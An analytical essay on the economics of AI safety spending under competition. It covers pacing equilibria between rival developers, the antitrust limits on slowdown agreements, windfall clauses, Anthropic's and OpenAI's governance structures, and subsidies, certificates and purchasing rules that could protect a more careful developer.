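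Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate *α* when it races and shrinks at rate *β* when its rival races. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of top speed. The chance of disaster per year is a constant *λ* whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* from its own progress but gets back (1 − *g*)*β* because its rival has slowed too. The net cost is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full (1 − *g*)*α*. Comparing these costs with the risk gives three outcomes:

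- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing.
- If *λ* lies between the two costs, they may pace or race. Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down if the other won't.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival races, so the firms won't both race forever.

If *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the two costs are 10% and 25% a year. They would fall to 4% and 10% if safety research moved at 80% of top speed. A government that pays for faster safety research could therefore make restraint profitable at risk levels where firms would otherwise race.

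A leader only slightly ahead of safety research may pause until the research catches up, even though its rival uses the pause to close the gap, but a leader far ahead won't pause because the wait would be too long and the danger would continue throughout.

The model leaves out firms' cash reserves and the possibility that they exit the market. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatient firms are less willing to pace when the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. A price war would probably make pacing harder, because a developer that expects to run out of money in two years has little reason to care about a danger that peaks in five.

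### How developers could check each other

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not notice for months that a developer has sped up. By then the cheater has a lead it can keep. Fudenberg and Koh work out the longest detection delay at which pacing still holds. The table applies their formula to the example, with *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 25%.

| Yearly risk while AI is ahead of safety research | Can the firms sustain pacing? | Longest delay before a rival notices |
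|---|---|---|
| 8% | No | None |
| 11% | Yes, if rivals notice soon enough | 5 months |
| 15% | Yes, if rivals notice soon enough | 28 months |
| 30% | Yes | Any |

At a risk of 11%, pacing would collapse if internal progress stayed hidden for a year but could hold if evaluators reported it every three months. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as one evaluator that could do this. Constantin reports that Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

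Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival punishes cheating by starting to race once it discovers it. That threat can keep both firms from cheating, but carrying it out brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. A fine or a ban on releasing the model would punish the cheater without starting a race.

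### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a safety motive is a weak defense. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. The Court ruled that an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. AI developers who agreed to keep prices up to pay for safety could expect the same ruling.

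An agreement to slow down carries a similar risk, because customers would wait longer for better products. Eight days after Amodei's essay, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) described a suit by four consumers against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports their claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need to prove that the companies made an agreement, since a developer may lawfully slow down on its own.

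Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

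Developers may not need an antitrust waiver for every kind of joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more of this work than the debate suggests. For instance, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A bill backed by Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection was still an open question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put it to contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

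Developers cannot request a waiver in Europe. Constantin explains that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbor for standards that competitors agree on covers sustainability.

A regulator can sort proposed agreements between developers by how much customers would lose. Customers lose almost nothing when developers share attack reports or test methods. When developers agree to limit development, customers wait longer for better products, so the developers should have to show that the danger justifies the delay. Neither kind of agreement requires developers to discuss prices, and developers who do so are probably trying to end the price war.

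### Sharing extreme profits

Developers might also cut fewer corners on safety if winning were worth less. Under a windfall clause, each firm promises to donate a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival.

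Let *τ* be the share of the prize that the winner donates. A donated dollar is worth 1 − *d* of a kept dollar to every firm, because each cares somewhat about the good causes. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

*e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*)

When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the effective enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3. Without a clause, the safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the firms pledge 80% of the prize and *d* is 0.4, the effective enmity falls to 0.29, which is below the lead, so the winner takes full precautions. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68, and its rival's rises from 0 to 0.48.

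Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing the clause in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is dangerous. Since a firm that stays out also benefits from its rivals' caution, they suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. A harder problem is that a winner with enormous profits might be powerful enough to break its promise. This concern is justified, since OpenAI once capped its investors' returns but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

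The clause wouldn't help S much in a price war. S would still lose $1 billion a year more than U, and a $60 billion prize might be too small to count as a windfall. If the clause did apply, it would shrink the prize equally for both firms, so the first exit would come sooner but S's chance of outlasting U wouldn't change.

### Would a floor protect the leaders?

The administration's charge that large developers use safety rules to keep out competitors has some basis. If required tests cost $50 million, they would take 0.25% of annual sales from a developer that sells $20 billion a year and 50% from a start-up that sells $100 million. California's $500 million threshold spares the start-up, but a small developer can still build a dangerous model. A government could instead pay for small developers' tests.

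Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning. Whether the slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead depends on what the rule limits. If every developer may improve its models by only a certain amount each year, the firms stay in the same order. If the rule instead caps capability until safety research catches up, followers can keep advancing until they reach the leader, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei's second step calls for limits on the *rate* of progress, so the objection applies to his version.

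### Would it reward paperwork?

A law that requires developers to submit safety documents will mostly produce paperwork rather than safer models. Regulators can avoid this by requiring a specific result, such as a minimum share of attempts to get weapons instructions that a model must refuse, and using the same test for every developer.

Rules should require a result rather than a particular method, so that costs can fall as methods improve. A 2025 law that made every developer use Anthropic's first filters would have committed them to about 24 times the cost of the later ones. Developers may train their models to pass a known test, however, so regulators would need to keep some of the test questions secret and change them often.

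### Would sales go to foreign or open-weight rivals?

Some customers would switch to an exempt rival, since a $1 billion safety program adds $1 to S's cost per million tokens. But DeepSeek's V4 Flash already costs almost $10 less per million output tokens than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so the customers who care most about price had a reason to switch before any safety rule. A long mandatory delay is more dangerous to a regulated developer than the extra dollar, because it gives an exempt rival time to build an equally good model.

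Regulators can reduce the leak by applying the rule where a model is sold rather than where its developer is based. The European law works this way. A similar rule could cover companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, but not people who download a model and run it privately.

Amodei would address competition with China by combining safety rules at home with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports for this purpose. Export controls slow a rival's progress but don't make it spend more on safety, so only an agreement between the two governments could extend the minimum safety spending to Chinese developers. So far the United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would not require developers in either country to spend anything on safety.

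## Choosing protections for a single developer that pays more

If no rule binds every developer, firm S keeps spending $1 billion a year that firm U doesn't. The $60 billion prize then covers ten years of S's losses or twelve of U's. A protection can lower S's loss, raise its prize, add to its reserves, or change how willing either firm is to stay in the market.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on S in the example |
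|---|---|---|
| Founder control or a trust | S's willingness to stay | Shareholders can't force S to sell itself or cut its safety program |
| Retained earnings and patient investors | Reserves | Each extra $1 billion pays for one more year of the program |
| Free safety research, tools and tests worth $300 million a year | Loss | The prize covers 10.5 years of losses |
| Certificates and purchasing rules that bring in $400 million a year | Loss, through higher income | The prize covers 10.7 years |
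| A rival's promise to stop and assist | The rival's willingness to stay | S collects the prize sooner |

Rivals should be able to see the protection. In Myatt's model, the side with the weaker reputation usually gives in first, so U is more likely to keep fighting if it doesn't know that S has secure backing.

### Anthropic's public benefit status and voting shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as Inflection was. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

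Public benefit corporation status lets directors refuse a high offer for the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the contrasting example of Twitter, an ordinary company whose directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If S were a public benefit corporation, its directors could turn down $20 billion from a buyer that planned to cancel the safety program.

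But the status doesn't require S to have a safety program of any particular size. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the three interests, so the people whom weapons filters protect can't.

Anthropic's share classes add a second layer of protection. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five of them.

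| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

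The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, and selling more Class A shares won't change that (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal instead of named beneficiaries. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But according to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it probably has to act through the directors it elects. The trust also receives advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a very capable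 model (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end it, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Because of that power, AI Lab Watch had doubted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust now depends mainly on insiders.

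The founders' power has limits too. If most of them can't agree, their 50.1% follows the public's votes, and their share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, an arrangement companies once used to resist hostile takeovers.

### OpenAI's foundation

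OpenAI's commercial business is also a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it and holds a 26% stake, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses four of seven and the founders decide the rest | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who can stop a release? | The prospectus doesn't make this clear | The chief executive or a delegate decides, but the foundation's safety committee can halt it |
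| Does the guardian gain from profits? | Trustees have no financial stake | The foundation owns 26% |

OpenAI's safety committee has the stronger formal power, because it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

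OpenAI's history shows that a legal power can fail in practice. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. Even so, a board that wanted to stop a release could face the same pressure, especially if employees' wealth depended on the share price.

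The terms can also change. An expert told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure lowered its value when it went public, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask state attorneys general to loosen their 2025 agreement with it.

### Whether control protects safety spending

These structures mostly permit safety spending rather than require it. Anthropic's founders can keep a costly program that shareholders dislike, but they can also cut it. The trust was in place both when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 and when it delayed training its next model in November.

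The founders have money at stake as well. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

A developer that is merely permitted to spend on safety could protect that spending by writing a minimum safety budget into its charter and letting only an independent trust lower it. This would prevent adaptation but make selection more likely, because if S ran short of cash, it could no longer extend its runway by cutting the safety program and might have to leave the market. S would therefore need reserves set aside for the protected budget.

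Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. At the offer price, they were worth about $70 billion. S could set up a similar fund that paid only for its safety program, and a tenth of that amount would cover the program for seven years. However, S's shares would lose value just when S needed the money, so cash or shares in other companies would protect the program better.

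A trust that never objects may be weak, or it may have nothing to object to. Analysts can look for better evidence:

- Has the guardian ever delayed a release, or refused to reappoint a director?
- Does it fill its board seats promptly? In early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. Its three directors faced three others, and Anthropic's chief executive could normally break a tie.
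- Does it publish its rules? The trust's founding agreement was still private at that time.

### Why firms that retain earnings can last longer

Voting control doesn't help a developer that has run out of money. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) shows that survival also depends on how much a firm pays its owners.

In their model, earnings vary at random and add to the firm's capital. Payouts reduce the capital, and the firm fails when none is left. As a firm grows, each extra dollar it keeps earns less. A firm that maximizes the value of its payouts over time therefore keeps all its earnings until its capital reaches a certain level, then pays out any excess. Because its capital never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually ruin it.

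A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average can keep building up capital, and it has some chance of never failing. Suppose it earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out *w* a year, and starts with capital *y*. A standard result for this kind of random process gives its chance of surviving forever:

1 − *e*^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and earns an average of $2 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $5 billion, before any safety program.

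| Safety program | Payout to owners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything above $10 billion of capital | Certain failure, after about seven years on average |
| None | $1 billion a year | 55% chance of never failing |
| $1 billion a year | None | 55% chance of never failing |
| None | None | 80% chance of never failing |

A dollar spent on safety reduces a developer's reserves as much as a dollar paid to its owners. A careful developer whose owners forgo payouts can therefore outlast a careless one whose owners take as much as they can.

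But only a developer that makes money on average has this advantage. One that loses money on average, like S, will eventually fail even if it pays its owners nothing. Rivals may also retain their earnings. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends, so S can't count on U to weaken itself by paying them. Long computing contracts may matter more, because they commit cash that a developer could otherwise keep for bad years.

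Investors will fund a developer that doesn't maximize payouts if it still earns the return they require. Suppose they require 8% a year on $50 billion, and S could earn 12%, or $6 billion, but earns 10% after paying for its safety program. If a price war cuts its potential return to 9%, the program reduces that to 7%, and ordinary investors will refuse, so S will need backers who accept less than 8%.

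Dutta and Radner don't model takeovers and say including them might change the results. A company with a lot of spare cash can attract a buyer who wants to pay out the cash. A founder share like Anthropic's prevents that, so retained earnings and founder control work better together. Money that investors release only if losses fall offers little protection, for the reason Bolton and Scharfstein give.

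### When competition erodes ethical conduct

The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition spreads misconduct when misconduct lowers costs. A factory that employs children can pay lower wages and charge less, so its rivals may have to copy it or lose their customers, even if their owners are no greedier than before. Shleifer expected competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes people richer and they then become willing to pay more for ethical conduct. S may have only three years of cash, so that improvement could come too late to help it.

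Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) reach a more favorable conclusion in *The Morality of Markets*, finding that intense competition doesn't change the ethical choices of profitable firms that care about the consequences of what they do. The argument assumes that customers can see how ethical a product is. A firm can then improve its conduct and adjust its price so that its offer is as attractive as before. Its sales stay the same, so its choice depends on what the improvement costs, how much more customers will pay for it, and how much the owners value it, none of which changes with the intensity of competition.

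Suppose S's safety program costs $1 per million tokens. Customers would pay 40 cents more for the safer product, and S's owners value protecting outsiders at 80 cents. The benefits total $1.20, so S keeps the program. If S would earn a margin of $3 without the program, it earns $2.40 with it. If a price war cuts the margin without the program to $1, S still earns 40 cents with it and keeps the program.

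At 50 cents, however, S would lose 10 cents on every million tokens and would need reserves to continue, even though its owners' values hadn't changed. Dewatripont and Tirole recognize this exception and say that competition may lower the standards of highly ethical firms and nonprofits, which may therefore need protection.

*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) argues that markets convey information about ethical conduct imperfectly, so firms behave less ethically than they should, and that competition helps less ethical firms push out the most ethical ones. The argument is strong for AI because customers can rarely see how thoroughly a developer tests its models.

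Shleifer's child-labor example applies to filters that protect outsiders, while Dewatripont and Tirole's result applies to reliability, which business customers notice. Their result also suggests that public support would do more good for a careful developer that can barely cover its costs than for one with a healthy margin, such as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

### Public research, tools and tests

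A government can lower S's costs by paying for safety research and giving the results away. Suppose a public laboratory supplies tests and tools that S would otherwise have spent $300 million a year on. S's loss falls to $5.7 billion. U can use the tools too, but it wasn't buying any, so its loss stays at $5 billion.

Equal cash grants don't have this effect. If each firm received $300 million, S would still lose $1 billion more than U. The prize would cover 10.5 years of S's losses and 12.8 years of U's, so the gap between them would grow slightly. S could also spend a grant on price cuts or chips.

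Research that makes a safeguard cheaper may help even more. If a public laboratory had developed and published Anthropic's cheaper filters, every developer could have used them, and even U might have found them cheap enough to adopt.

Free tools don't necessarily add to safety. If S uses the laboratory's tests and dismisses its own testers, it lasts longer but tests no more than before. An analyst should check whether S's own spending falls by more than the help is worth. Other bad signs are research grants for work that developers' product teams would have done anyway, and public tests that every model passes year after year.

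### Certificates and purchasing rules

A certificate can raise S's income if it verifies something buyers can't check for themselves. For only S to benefit, the certificate must cost U more to earn than it would bring in. Suppose it requires a real safety program costing $1 billion and brings in $400 million of extra margin. S already has the program, so it gains $400 million. U would lose $600 million by qualifying, so it doesn't seek the certificate.

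If the certificate brought in $1.2 billion, U would qualify as well, and S would lose its advantage. A certificate that every firm obtains can still be useful, depending on what U did to get it. If U started testing and filtering, both firms would now pay for safety, so S would lose its handicap too and the certificate would work as a safety floor. If U only wrote documents, the standard is too low.

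Private buyers may pay little extra for protecting outsiders, so governments may have to create the demand. A government that spent $1 billion a year on AI and bought only from certified developers would bring S $400 million a year at a 40% margin, if only S qualified. Certification should cover risks to the public, not only the reliability and data security that buyers would demand anyway. A government can also use its purchasing power against S, as the Pentagon did against Anthropic when it objected to the company's restrictions.

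The certifier needs to be independent of the developers. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could assign and pay evaluators in the same way.

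A certifier that has never refused anyone deserves suspicion. A purchasing rule that officials routinely waive for urgent projects does too, because a developer without a certificate can then win the same contracts.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

Developers can also merge. If two firms like S ran one $1.2 billion safety program instead of two $1 billion programs, they would save $800 million a year. The merged firm would need to keep the safety rules as well as the staff, and it is uncertain whether Inflection's rules survived.

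OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter suggests that the promise might apply when the project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If U made such a promise and kept it, S could win much sooner. If U left after two years, S would have lost $12 billion to gain a $60 billion prize and U's help. But the promise protects careful developers only if less careful ones make it. If S alone made it, S might leave the market for a rival that merely seemed safe.

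OpenAI has never announced that it was using the promise. There are several likely reasons:

- OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and it would have to admit that the rival was ahead.
- The lead changes hands often. If "success" means getting there first, three evenly matched developers each have at most a one-in-three chance, so none of them meets the suggested condition.
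- An agreement between rivals to stop competing could break competition law.
- Investors who paid for OpenAI's computing expect it to compete.

The promise is also hard to enforce, because the charter states principles and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It isn't a contract with a rival. The powers Stokel-Walker describes in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California concern directors and model releases and don't require OpenAI to assist anyone.

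A stronger version of the promise would name an outside judge and a measurable condition, such as a six-month lead on agreed tests. The developers would ask competition authorities to review it in advance. If a careful rival then met the condition and the developer changed the definition or kept competing without explanation, outsiders would know that the promise had failed.
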